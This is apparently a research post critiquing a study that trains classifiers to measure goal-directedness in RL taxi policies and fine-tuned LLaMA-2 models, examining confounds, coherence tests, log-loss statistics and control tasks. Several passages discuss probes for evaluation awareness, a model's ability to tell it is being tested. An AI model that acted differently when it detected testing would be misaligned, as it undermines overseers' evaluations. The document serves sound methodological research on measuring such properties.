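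The remedy is also hard to apply to neural networks. A classifier that reads activations also reads their sizes, and nobody has a clean way to separate the part of the activations that determines the action from the part that reflects the scale of the training signal.

### Task performance

Xu and Rivera say that a goal-directedness classifier should not merely measure how well a policy performs. If it did, they would be assuming that training a policy in a certain way makes it goal-directed, which is the hypothesis they want to test.

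Everitt and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness accounts for capability, so an agent that is bad at measuring can build a mediocre tower and still be fully goal-directed. Task difficulty can also lower performance in this way. When Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate text grids, the share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger and the obstacles denser. Distance to the goal mattered mainly on the larger grids. The model and its instructions stayed the same, so it would be odd to conclude that the model was less goal-directed on larger grids.

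Performance is a likely confound in the taxi experiments because sparse rewards are harder to find. After the same 10,000 episodes, a policy trained on five rewarded states may be much further from its optimum than one trained on 500. The April post controlled for the number of episodes, but says in retrospect that controlling for how well each policy did on its own reward function might have been better. One could do this by stopping every run when the policy reaches, say, 90% of the best achievable reward. The sparse runs would then need more training, which could itself be a confound, so it would probably be necessary to run the experiment both ways, matching once on episodes and once on performance.

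### How often a policy stays put

Self-loops, where an action leaves the state unchanged, were the best single predictor in the ten-state problems, and the taxi game has even more opportunities for them. Of the 100 combinations of a square and a direction, 32 run into a wall. Trying to pick up or drop off the passenger does nothing in at least about 97% of states. A random policy therefore self-loops in roughly 54% of states. A good policy does so in almost none, because every wasted step lowers the reward.

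The main evidence that the classifiers use this variable comes from the third set of test policies, where replacing some of the staying actions pushed the ratings further towards URS. We would expect this if a URS/UPS classifier treats staying as a sign of randomness.

In these policies, staying looks much more like a confound than a component of goal-directedness. A taxi trained for 20,000 episodes has little reason to stay put in any state it normally visits. Most of the remaining staying actions are probably in states that training rarely or never reached, including the 96 that can't occur. If so, removing them would hardly change how the taxi drives, but the ratings still changed.

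### Wentworth's test of coherence

Xu and Rivera also tried to break their classifiers by giving them policies that should score low on a different definition. It comes from Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, and it asks whether a policy's choices could all serve some outcome far in the future. Suppose that only the final state matters and nothing earned on the way counts. The value of a state at time t is then the value of the best state that the agent can reach in one step:

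$$V_t(s) = \max_{a} V_{t+1}(s')$$

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. This is the Bellman equation, the standard consistency condition for values, with an immediate payoff of zero. A policy is coherent if there is some value function that satisfies this equation and for which the policy always moves to the best available state.

Wentworth gives the example of an incoherent policy that swaps a carrot for a pizza, a pizza for a cookie and a cookie for a carrot. The first two choices imply that a cookie is worth more than a carrot, and the third implies the opposite. We could make the policy coherent by saying that all three are worth the same, but with enough such cycles everything has to be worth the same. To exclude this trivial answer, we can either require a coherent policy to choose at random between equally good options or ban constant value functions.

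In the two-room problem, "swap" fails the test because it prefers room 1 when in room 0 and room 0 when in room 1. "Stay" also fails, because it prefers whichever room it is in. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes the same point about any environment where the agent can always reach every state: a policy that never moves is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. The two "always" policies pass. The score G separates the policies in the same way if rewards depend on the room where a step ends, but not if each transition has its own reward, because "swap" then scores slightly above 1.

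The zero-reward condition is essential, because every policy is optimal for some reward function that gives rewards at each step. The test is also uninformative in some environments, such as text generation by a language model. There, the state is the text so far, and once two texts differ, they can never lead to the same state. No choice can therefore contradict another, so every such policy is coherent.

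### The scrambled taxis

Xu and Rivera made incoherent policies by switching 70 to 80 of the actions in ordinary taxi policies, about 15% of them, so that the taxi would get stuck in loops. On a trip through ten different states picked at random, a taxi would reach at least one altered action about 80% of the time. Yet the classifiers gave these policies roughly the same goal-directedness as the originals.

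Xu and Rivera then relabelled every action, adding one to the even numbers and subtracting one from the odd ones. This swaps south with north, east with west, and pick-up with drop-off, so the new taxi drives north when it should drive south. The ratings still didn't change. Xu and Rivera note that a policy that stayed in a state before the relabelling still stays there, and conclude that the classifiers measure something like how often a policy stays put, rather than Wentworth's coherence.

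The negative half of this conclusion is well supported, but the positive half is weaker, partly because the relabelling doesn't preserve staying exactly. An illegal pick-up usually becomes an illegal drop-off, which also leaves the taxi in place. But when we reverse the direction, 28 of the 32 ways to drive into a wall become real moves, and 28 real moves become collisions. A taxi in the bottom row that should go north now drives into the southern wall forever. If the classifiers measured staying precisely, the ratings should have shifted somewhat.

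The classifier's output may also simply be stuck near one end of its scale. It would then give nearly everything the same rating, and the two unchanged ratings would be weak evidence of which variable it uses. The policies that stay less are more informative because their ratings changed.

Ignoring the scrambling may not have been a mistake for a USS/URS classifier. A taxi stuck in loops is very improbable under both sparse and dense rewards, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be anything. The URS/UPS classifier was the one meant to recognise broken policies. So a USS/URS score means little until another test has established that the policy is pursuing a reward at all.

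### Whether coherence is the wrong standard

Xu and Rivera reply that Wentworth's definition may not suit their purposes. To check, they tracked the quantity

$$\left|Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right|$$

while training an ordinary taxi policy. With no immediate payoff and a discount factor near 1, it should approach zero as the Q-values become optimal. Instead, it grew. They concede that the comparison is probably unfair, because their classifiers don't rate taxi policies as maximally goal-directed in the first place, but they conclude that zero payoff is a very strong assumption.

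Learning the game's rewards can produce this growth by itself, however coherent the resulting behaviour is. Q-learning moves each entry towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so once the table has converged, the quantity above is the size of the immediate reward. In the taxi game, that is 1 for an ordinary move and 10 for most attempts to pick up or drop off. If the table starts near zero, so does the quantity, and it has to rise as the program learns. Wentworth also has a version of the test for policies, which needs no Q-values. A taxi that always takes the shortest route to a delivery passes it, because one can assign higher values to states that are closer to the delivery.

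The reply is weaker because reward maximisers in this experiment mostly can't be incoherent. The URS and USS rewards were assigned to states, and the taxi can stay put almost anywhere by attempting an illegal pick-up. With a discount factor close to 1, the best plan is roughly to drive to the most rewarding state within reach and stay there. A policy that does this is coherent in Wentworth's sense. Scrambled policies should therefore score low on Xu and Rivera's own definition, at least when the comparison is with random policies.

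### Two versions with different results

The April post reported much better results. Its classifiers gave scrambled policies lower ratings and agreed with the researchers' intuitions about which policies were coherent. Several things changed between the two versions:

| | April 2024 post | October 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse class | Rewards only on states that end an episode | Rewards on 1% of all states |
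| Dense class | A random reward for every transition | A random reward for every state |
| Training per policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Ordinary taxi policies | Resembled the sparse class, up to about 10,000 episodes | Resembled the dense class |
| Scrambled policies | Lower rating than the originals | About the same rating |

The new sparse class could account for both reversals. If rewards come only at the end of an episode, policies from the sparse class tend to head towards an ending, whereas policies from the dense class may circle in a rewarding area. An ordinary taxi also heads towards an ending, so it looks sparse, while a scrambled taxi gets stuck before reaching one and looks less sparse. In the October version, both classes can settle in a rewarding state, so neither reaching the end of the episode nor getting stuck distinguishes them.

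If this explanation is right, the April classifiers passed the scrambling test because they had learned to detect whether a policy finishes its episodes. That is closer to measuring goal-directedness than counting self-loops is, but a policy could also finish every episode by accident or because the layout leads it to the end. The explanation is a guess, because the researchers changed the rewards, the training length and the mix of training policies at the same time. Repeating the October experiment with the April rewards would test it with little effort.

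Another result suggests that the choice of classes matters a great deal. When Xu and Rivera assigned rewards to 10% of states instead of 1%, all the test policies came out much closer to USS. This kind of rating describes which of two particular batches a policy resembles more, so the same policy can get a different rating when the batches change.

The paper's main text claims more than these results justify. It states that the classifiers measure "a consistent property that is goal-directedness" and don't overfit to confounding variables. But the appendix describes the failed test as negative evidence and calls the taxi generalisation experiments "incomplete/inconclusive". Xu and Rivera revised the paper in November 2024, but only to update the acknowledgements, so both statements remain in it. The appendix is more convincing, because the taxi experiments are the ones in which they altered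 policies to find out what the classifiers were using.

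## What a low loss on held-out policies shows

Xu and Rivera judge their classifiers by their loss on policies they didn't train on and by whether they still work on a second dataset. The argument from the loss has four steps:

1. The classifier has a low loss on held-out policies.
2. So the two classes differ systematically.
3. The classes differ only in goal-directedness.
4. So the classifier measures goal-directedness.

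The inference from step 1 to step 2 is sound if there are enough held-out policies, and statisticians use it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a procedure in which one labels the data by sample, trains a classifier on part of it and measures the classifier's accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical, the accuracy should stay near 50%. An accuracy well above that means that the distributions differ, but the accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how.

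Step 3 is a claim about how the researchers made the classes, so even a very low loss isn't evidence for it. For example, a classifier could reach a loss near zero by detecting a habit of going south in taxi states that never occur. As stated, step 3 is almost certainly false for the taxi classes, since they probably also differ in how much the policies learned and how often they stay put. The argument would still work if the classifier ignored these other differences, but a low loss doesn't show that either.

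### How to read a log loss

Raising e to the power of minus the log loss gives the typical probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label (strictly, the geometric mean). For two equally common classes:

| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct label | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 0.50 (guessing) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 42% |
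| 0.2 | 0.82 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 93% |

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, note that the expected loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. The improvement over guessing, shown in the last column, is therefore at most the information that the input carries about the label. If the expected loss is 0.2, a policy carries on average at least 0.49 nats of information about its class, out of a possible 0.69. That information could come from anything that differs between the classes.

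A loss of 0.6 can come from a nearly perfect classifier when the classes overlap heavily, as in the two-room example, where the lowest possible loss is 0.597. It can also come from a poor classifier on classes that are easy to separate.

A loss near zero can mean that the classifier has found something other than goal-directedness. If we have reason to think that one policy in ten is equally likely under both sampling methods, no classifier that uses only goal-directedness can get below about 0.07, so a loss of 0.02 would mean that it had found something else. But we rarely know the overlap this precisely, and in a large environment many weak but genuine signs of goal-directedness could add up to near-certainty. A very low loss is therefore a reason to look for a trivial difference between the two samples, but doesn't prove that there is one.

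*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives an example where the difference that probes picked up was trivial. Probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct distinguished test questions from ordinary user requests with almost 100% accuracy, but the test questions came in rigid formats such as multiple choice. When Devbunova had another model rewrite user requests in those formats, a probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests.

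A very low loss can also make the score G unreliable, because of the density-chasm problem that Rhodes and colleagues describe.

### The taxi classifiers

In the taxi game, Xu and Rivera had 50 policies of each class. They report test losses below 0.2 "with enough epochs" (passes through the training data), and they admitted a classifier to the ensemble if its test loss was below 0.6. Given their reported dataset size and test/train ratio, the test set seems to have contained roughly ten to twenty policies.

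The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n policies is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 held-out policies, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 11 percentage points for a classifier that guesses and 7 points for one that is right 90% of the time. With ten, it is 16 points for a classifier that guesses.

The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors is also unreliable at this sample size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows intervals for 20 questions that extend past 100% or have zero width. If a classifier gets 19 of 20 policies right, the interval runs from about 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval has zero width, although a classifier with a true accuracy of 86% would also do so about one time in twenty.

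Even so, a small test set can support step 2. If the labels were coin flips, the probability that a given classifier reaches a test loss of L or lower on n policies would be at most

$$e^{-n(\log 2 - L)}$$

A useless classifier would reach a loss of 0.2 on 20 policies at most about once in 19,000 tries, and on ten policies at most about once in 140. So at least with 20 policies, a loss of 0.2 is strong evidence that the classes differ. The admission threshold of 0.6 is much easier to meet. A useless classifier could pass it on 20 policies up to 16% of the time, although most would pass less often.

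These figures assume that the researchers test one classifier once. An earlier account, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, says that the low losses came "with the right parameters and enough tries". In the paper, learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.1 and training lasted between 80 and 150 epochs. The ensemble included only classifiers that did well on the test set. Once researchers have used a test loss to select classifiers, it is no longer a fair estimate of the loss on new policies.

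An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a classifier always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9 and is right for 87% of policies, which makes its true loss 0.39. About 6% of the time, it will label all 20 policies in a test set correctly and get a test loss of 0.11. If researchers test 40 such classifiers, each on 20 new policies, there is about a 92% chance that at least one gets a test loss below 0.2. That classifier would look much better than it is, because all 40 have a true loss of 0.39.

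The selection also affects the ratings. Xu and Rivera mention that URS/UPS classifiers with higher test losses tended to rate the tree-search policies as less goal-directed than the underlying Q-learning policies. A different threshold for the ensemble could therefore have changed that comparison.

The remedy is to choose the classifiers on one set of policies and report their loss on a separate set. All the taxi experiments together took about three hours on a laptop, so another thousand test policies would probably take about a day, and would reduce the standard error to at most 1.6 points.

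### What the error bars leave out

Xu and Rivera put error bars on the taxi ratings by comparing the outputs of 30 to 40 classifiers. If these classifiers all learned from the same hundred policies, the bars show how much a rating changes when someone retrains the classifier, but not how much it would change with a new batch of training policies. For a rating averaged over K classifiers, the variance is roughly

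$$\sigma^2_{\text{policies}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{retraining}}}{K}$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. With 40 classifiers, the second term contributes an error of only 0.16, but the full error is still 1.01, and training more classifiers would reduce only the second term.

Close agreement between the classifiers isn't evidence against a confound either. If all 40 learned to count self-loops, they would agree very well.

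### One network is one example

A related mistake, which statisticians call *pseudoreplication*, is to count many measurements of the same thing as independent evidence. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from a single run of a simulated network, which amount to "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It recommends counting units at the level at which the experiment's conditions are independently redrawn.

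For a goal-directedness classifier, several levels are possible, and a low loss means something different at each:

| What is new in the test set | What a low loss then supports |
|---|---|
| Activations from the same networks | These particular networks differ |
| Policies for the same environment | The two procedures give different policies in this environment |
| Environments | The difference recurs in environments of this type |
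| Training runs with new random seeds | The difference is larger than ordinary variation between runs |
| Base models | The difference isn't peculiar to one model |

In the ten-state problems, every policy had its own MDP, so an ordinary split already tested the classifier on new environments, though all of them had guaranteed self-loops. In the taxi game, every policy came from a separate training run with its own reward function, but the game and the learning program stayed the same.

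The language-model experiments are the weakest in this respect. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-2-7B for each class and trained a classifier on the two models' activations. Even with thousands of activations, this gives only one example per class. They report that repeating the experiments with a different seed made a negligible difference, which is some reassurance if they repeated the fine-tuning and not just the classifier training.

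A standard formula shows why more activations don't help. If measurements from the same network have a correlation of ρ, then m of them are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand activations are worth 9.9 and a million are worth 10. Recent work on language models increasingly takes this into account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), for example, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one measurement, counting every row separately would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold.

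Two networks fine-tuned on the same data can also differ just because their random seeds differed. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times on the same data, changing only the seed. For each network, they listed the 10,000 pairs of internal features that were most strongly active together. They measured the distance between two networks as the share of all listed pairs that appeared in only one of the two lists. The fine-tuned networks were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other.

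A classifier might therefore be able to tell apart the activations of two networks trained on the same loss with different seeds. This would be worth testing, because if a classifier can do this, separating a sparse model from a dense one is little evidence that it detects goal-directedness.

Chen and colleagues also work out how much a given number of runs can prove. Suppose we give every run a score, and the scores of the two groups don't overlap at all. If the groups don't really differ, the probability of this is at most

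$$\frac{2\, n_1!\, n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

for groups of n₁ and n₂ runs. With one run in each group, the formula gives 1, since two different numbers never overlap. With three in each it gives 0.1, and with four about 0.03. The average output of a goal-directedness classifier could serve as the score, as long as the classifier trained on other runs. So it takes at least four new models per class to reach the usual 5% standard by this method, however many activations each model supplies.

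### Control tasks

Researchers who probe neural networks have long known that high accuracy can be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations, and standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict emotions. Probes and similar methods can likewise give plausible results on networks with random weights.

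Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to check whether a probe succeeds by memorising. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language network. A probe may succeed at this because the network encodes parts of speech, or because the probe memorises which tag goes with which word. To measure memorisation, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

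| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network can learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

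Voita and Titov measure the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. They imagine a sender who transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. In one version, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next batch, so a pattern that can be learned from few examples takes few bits to send. On one layer of ELMo, probes reached similar accuracies on the real and random tags (97.5% and 91.9%), but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515.

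The real task and the control task may not be equally hard. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which isn't how real language works.

The main problem with using these two methods for goal-directedness is that they detect memorisation, and a confound is a real regularity, not something the classifier has memorised. A rule such as "the policy goes south in unvisited states" is easy to learn and works on new policies, so a classifier that used it would have high selectivity and a very short message. Passing these checks therefore strengthens step 2 but does not support step 3.

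A control task also needs randomly labelled items that appear in both the training and test sets, as words do. We would learn little from giving individual taxi policies random labels, since a classifier can only guess the label of a policy it hasn't seen. But in the language-model setting, we could train several models, give each a random label, and split their activations at random between the training and test sets. A classifier that did well on this task would have learned to recognise individual models.

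### Baselines that see only the confound

Researchers can get closer to step 3 by building the control around a variable they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether patching a model with a given state from its written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept position as predictive as before but removed every other link between state and label. The real probes did better than the shuffled-label ones in all 50 cases, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

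The same control would be easy to apply to taxi policies. One could group policies with similar numbers of self-loops, shuffle the class labels within each group, and retrain the classifier. If the original classifier did no better than the retrained one, it would have learned nothing useful beyond the number of self-loops.

A simpler method is to train a second classifier on the suspected confound alone. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that use a language model's activations to predict which capabilities a request calls for. It compares them with classifiers that are given only the text of the request. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, and two of the stronger text classifiers were right about 62% of the time. The probes therefore seem to use information that these text classifiers miss.

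In the taxi game, the obvious baselines are the number of self-loops, the overall frequency of each action and the actions in the 96 states that never occur. If one of these alone gave a loss of 0.2, the full classifier's loss of 0.2 would be no evidence that it measures anything deeper, though it still might. If all of them gave losses near 0.693, that would rule out those variables as explanations, but not untested ones.

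### A result that depends on the prompt

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applies both kinds of check to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. The usual method subtracts the average activations on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. The model's score is how far the resulting direction's AUC is from 0.5 on held-out examples, in the layer that separates them best. Researchers had compared these scores across models and disagreed about whether they rise or fall with model size.

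Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text into each. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and the published results on both sides fall within this range. Correlations over four models are normally very noisy, but the trends for the 36 pairs on one half of the held-out examples correlated at 0.78 with the trends on the other half, so most of the variation came from the prompts.

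Consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. Different prompts ranked the models differently, and more test examples can't fix that. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a comparison between models was 0.018 with one pair of prompts. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test examples, but to 0.541 with unlimited prompt pairs. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine pairs if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest.

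A baseline that used only the words of the held-out examples separated the classes with an AUC of 0.993. This is unsurprising because one class consisted of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. The baseline was trained on these labels and the probes were not, so comparing their scores isn't fair, but the result shows that a classifier can reach an AUC well above 0.5 without detecting any sense of being tested.

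These probes are differences between averages and can't memorise labels in the usual way, so Noël had to adapt the control task. One of the earlier studies had built its direction from 204 pairs of prompts. Noël reversed the subtraction in randomly chosen pairs, which leaves a direction with no consistent content. Such directions averaged 70% to 116% of the published scores and exceeded them in two of eight cases.

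The main figures come from four models of one family. In two other families, the sign of the trend again depended on the prompts and the model again accounted for a small share of the variance, though the exact numbers differed. Noël doesn't claim that models can't recognise a test. One published trend also held after the only correction Noël could apply to it, which lowered its correlation from 0.60 to 0.56.

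For a goal-directedness classifier, the choice of sampling methods has the same role as the prompts. All the held-out policies share that choice, so testing on more of them can't show how much the classifier's ratings depend on it. The choice matters in the taxi game, where rewarding 10% of states instead of 1% moved all the ratings towards USS. A study that followed Noël's approach would construct the classes in many ways, varying the sparsity, the learning algorithm and the length of training, and train a separate classifier on each version. If these classifiers ranked the same new policies in different orders, we couldn't tell which ranking to believe from any one classifier's low held-out loss.

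## What success on a second dataset shows

Xu and Rivera's other argument for their classifiers is that the classifiers still work on data from a different source. For language models, they write that if the score "captures a real phenomenon and is not noise", it should be feasible to train a classifier, and that classifier should also recognise sparsely trained models on other datasets.

Success on a second dataset rules out noise and memorisation, but not confounds. If researchers create the labels by the same procedure both times, any by-product of that procedure will occur with the label in both datasets.

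If a classifier relies only on a confound, its accuracy on a second dataset equals the share of examples where the confound agrees with the label. Success on that dataset therefore rules out only the confounds that no longer track the label there. A dataset may look very different from the first and still preserve a confound's correlation with the label.

### One token, ten tokens or all of them

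In the 2024 language-model experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

Instead of drawing reward functions, they varied the loss function. Write $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$, which is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. For a text of $T$ tokens, the two losses are

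$$L_{\text{dense}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t, \qquad L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in S} \ell_t$$

where $S$ is a random set of $n$ positions, and $n$ is 1 or 10. The idea is that a loss on a few tokens resembles a reward on a few states. The sparse models thus stand in for the USS class and the dense ones for URS.

Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on the activations of two GSM8K models, one with the one-token loss and one with the dense loss. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of LLaMA-2 on Orca Math, another set of school math problems, with each of the three losses. The classifier rated the one-token copy most sparse, the ten-token copy next and the dense copy least sparse. A second classifier, trained only on a ten-token and a dense model, gave the same order.

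The paper gives few figures. Accuracy was above 70% for the dense loss, and it rose with the number of training steps. Accuracy on one class is weak evidence, because a classifier that labelled everything dense would score 100% on it. The order of the three copies is better evidence, because the copies were new networks and the classifier can't have relied on accidental features of the two networks it was trained on.

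However, three networks can be ranked in six orders, so chance alone would produce the expected order one time in six. Using many activations from each network doesn't change this, because it only counts the same three networks many times. If the second classifier rated the same three networks, its agreement isn't an independent success either.

Even if the order is real, it fits any variable that rises or falls steadily with the number of tokens in the loss. The improvement with training steps rules out few other explanations. In LoRA's standard form, the added matrices contribute nothing at first, so if these are fine-tuning steps, all the copies start out identical and then diverge, whatever the cause.

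Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up biases of their fine-tuning process in general, and that they haven't shown that the results carry over to other types of model. They recommend adding networks trained with various settings and on more datasets.

### The same gradient on average

 

A short calculation makes this worry more specific. It is an analysis of the loss functions and doesn't appear in Xu and Rivera's paper. Suppose the program draws a fresh random set $S$ at every training step. Each position then has a probability of $n/T$ of being in $S$, so

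$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\nabla L_{\text{sparse}}\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{n}{T}\,\nabla \ell_t$$

$$= \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \ell_t = \nabla L_{\text{dense}}$$

The gradient determines how the weights change at each step. For a network with given weights, the one-token loss therefore pushes in the same direction as the dense loss on average, and equally hard. The two losses have the same objective, which is to predict every token well. (If the texts vary in length and the program draws one token from each, tokens in short texts count for somewhat more, but this has nothing to do with sparsity.)

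Drawing the positions once per text and keeping them would make little difference. Over many texts, the loss would still cover every kind of token, and the model couldn't predict which tokens would count.

What differs is the noise. Write σ² for the variance of the gradient from one token to another within a text. The variance that comes from using only $n$ of the $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{T-n}{T-1}$$

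For a text of 200 tokens, this is σ² with one token, about 0.1σ² with ten, and zero with all 200. Noise alone would therefore put the three models in the same order as the classifiers did.

Noise can also affect how much a model learns. Adam, a common optimiser for this kind of fine-tuning, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If the true gradient is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the typical size is √10 ≈ 3.2, and the useful part of each step shrinks to about a third of what it would be without noise. With Adam, the one-token model would probably have learned less than the dense model after the same number of steps. The amount of training would then be a confound, as it was in the taxi game.

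Xu and Rivera expect USS policies to be far-sighted because an agent in an MDP with sparse rewards often has to pass through many unrewarded states to reach a rewarded one. Sparse rewards may also make the learning signal noisy, and that noise may lead to a different kind of network, but this isn't why sparse rewards were supposed to matter.

Fine-tuning on a fixed text does not require a model to choose outputs that lead to reward later. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, whatever it predicted before, so no prediction can bring it closer to a rewarded position. The loss on a late token can change the model's computations at earlier tokens, because later predictions use those computations, but it never rewards an earlier output for its consequences.

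### What the printed code computes

The calculation assumes that the predictions and the correct tokens come from the same positions. We can't confirm this from the code in the paper's appendix, because Xu and Rivera don't print one of the helper functions. The sparse loss calls this function twice, once to extract random tokens from the model's logits (the raw scores behind its predictions) and once to extract them from the labels. If the function draws new positions on every call, the program compares the prediction at one position with the correct token from another.

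That would be a very different objective. Let $f(v)$ be the share of the text's tokens that are $v$, and $p_s(v)$ the probability that the model gives to $v$ at position $s$. The expected loss is then

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{v} f(v)\log p_s(v)$$

This is lowest when the model predicts the overall token frequencies at every position. If 10% of the tokens are commas, for example, the model should give a comma a 10% probability everywhere. The sparse models would learn to ignore context, and a classifier could easily recognise that on any dataset.

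The reported order is mild evidence against this reading. If the reading were right, the ten-token model would have had the same odd objective with less noise, so it should have moved further from the dense model than the one-token model did. The classifiers instead placed it between the two.

A third possibility is that the sparse loss was computed on the last $n$ tokens. The paper defines it with a random subset, but the text beside the definition and a comment in the code both refer to the last $n$ tokens. GSM8K solutions end with the final answer, so a loss on the last tokens would be a real change of objective.

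| Source of the predictions and labels | What the sparse model learns | How it differs from the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| The same random positions | To predict every token | More noise, and probably less learning |
| Separately drawn random positions | Token frequencies, regardless of context | An objective that makes context useless |
| The last $n$ positions | To predict the end of the solution | An objective closer to a sparse reward |

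The printed code can't be exactly what Xu and Rivera ran for ten tokens, because it reshapes the logits to −n rows. The software infers the number of rows when given −1, but −10 causes an error. The dense loss may also be wrong, because it compares the logits at each position with the label at the same position, although a language model's logits predict the next token. Unless an earlier step shifted the labels by one, the dense model learned to repeat the current token.

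All of these differences would also be present in Orca Math, because the procedure was the same there. Success on the second dataset therefore can't show which of them the classifier detected.

### A model trained on preferences

Xu and Rivera also tried the one-token classifier on a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The classifier labelled the model as sparse with about 66% accuracy. Xu and Rivera call the result tentative, but count it as confirmation that the classifier generalises, because DPO "only backpropagates once per sequence of text".

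That isn't a clear reason to call DPO sparse. Ordinary fine-tuning can also combine all the token losses into one number and backpropagate once. The DPO loss depends on the log-probability of each whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Every token of both responses therefore contributes to the gradient. DPO is sparse in the sense that it gets only one judgement per pair of responses, so whether it belongs with the one-token loss depends on which sense of "sparse" we use.

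An earlier account, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, contains the opposite guess, that models trained with DPO probably won't look very "coherent" (similar to the sparse class) because DPO has no reward function. If either result could have been counted as a success, the 66% is weak support for the classifier.

A useful comparison would be the classifier's rating of an untouched LLaMA-2, or of one fine-tuned on the same responses with the dense loss. A classifier with two labels assigns one of them even to a network unlike anything in its training data, and 66% might be typical for such networks.

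### What changes between GSM8K and Orca Math

Success on Orca Math shows that the classifier can't depend entirely on wording peculiar to GSM8K or on quirks of the two networks that supplied its training data. But the base model, fine-tuning method, loss functions and subject stayed the same, so the result doesn't exclude explanations based on those.

The shared subject may matter more than it seems. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations. They detected these biases even on the first few tokens of random text by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning.

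This suggests one way the LLaMA-2 classifier could have worked. Training on GSM8K would leave a trace of mathematics problems in both models, and a stronger one in the dense model if it learned more. Orca Math would leave a similar trace, so a classifier that measured the trace's strength would succeed there too. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to check by fine-tuning the test models on something far from mathematics, such as legal contracts.

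A different base model would be a harder test. All the copies of LLaMA-2 started from the same weights, so a given activation probably has much the same role in each. Separately trained networks lack this correspondence, so a classifier trained on one can't simply be applied to another.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports an experiment that may show what happens without a common starting point. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers performed at chance. The researchers conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

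That conclusion seems too strong. If the networks had hidden layers, reordering the neurons in a layer could make the list of weights look quite different without changing what the network does. A simple classifier might then fail even if each network clearly encoded its task. But the result is a reason to doubt that a classifier that works on copies of one model would also work on other models.

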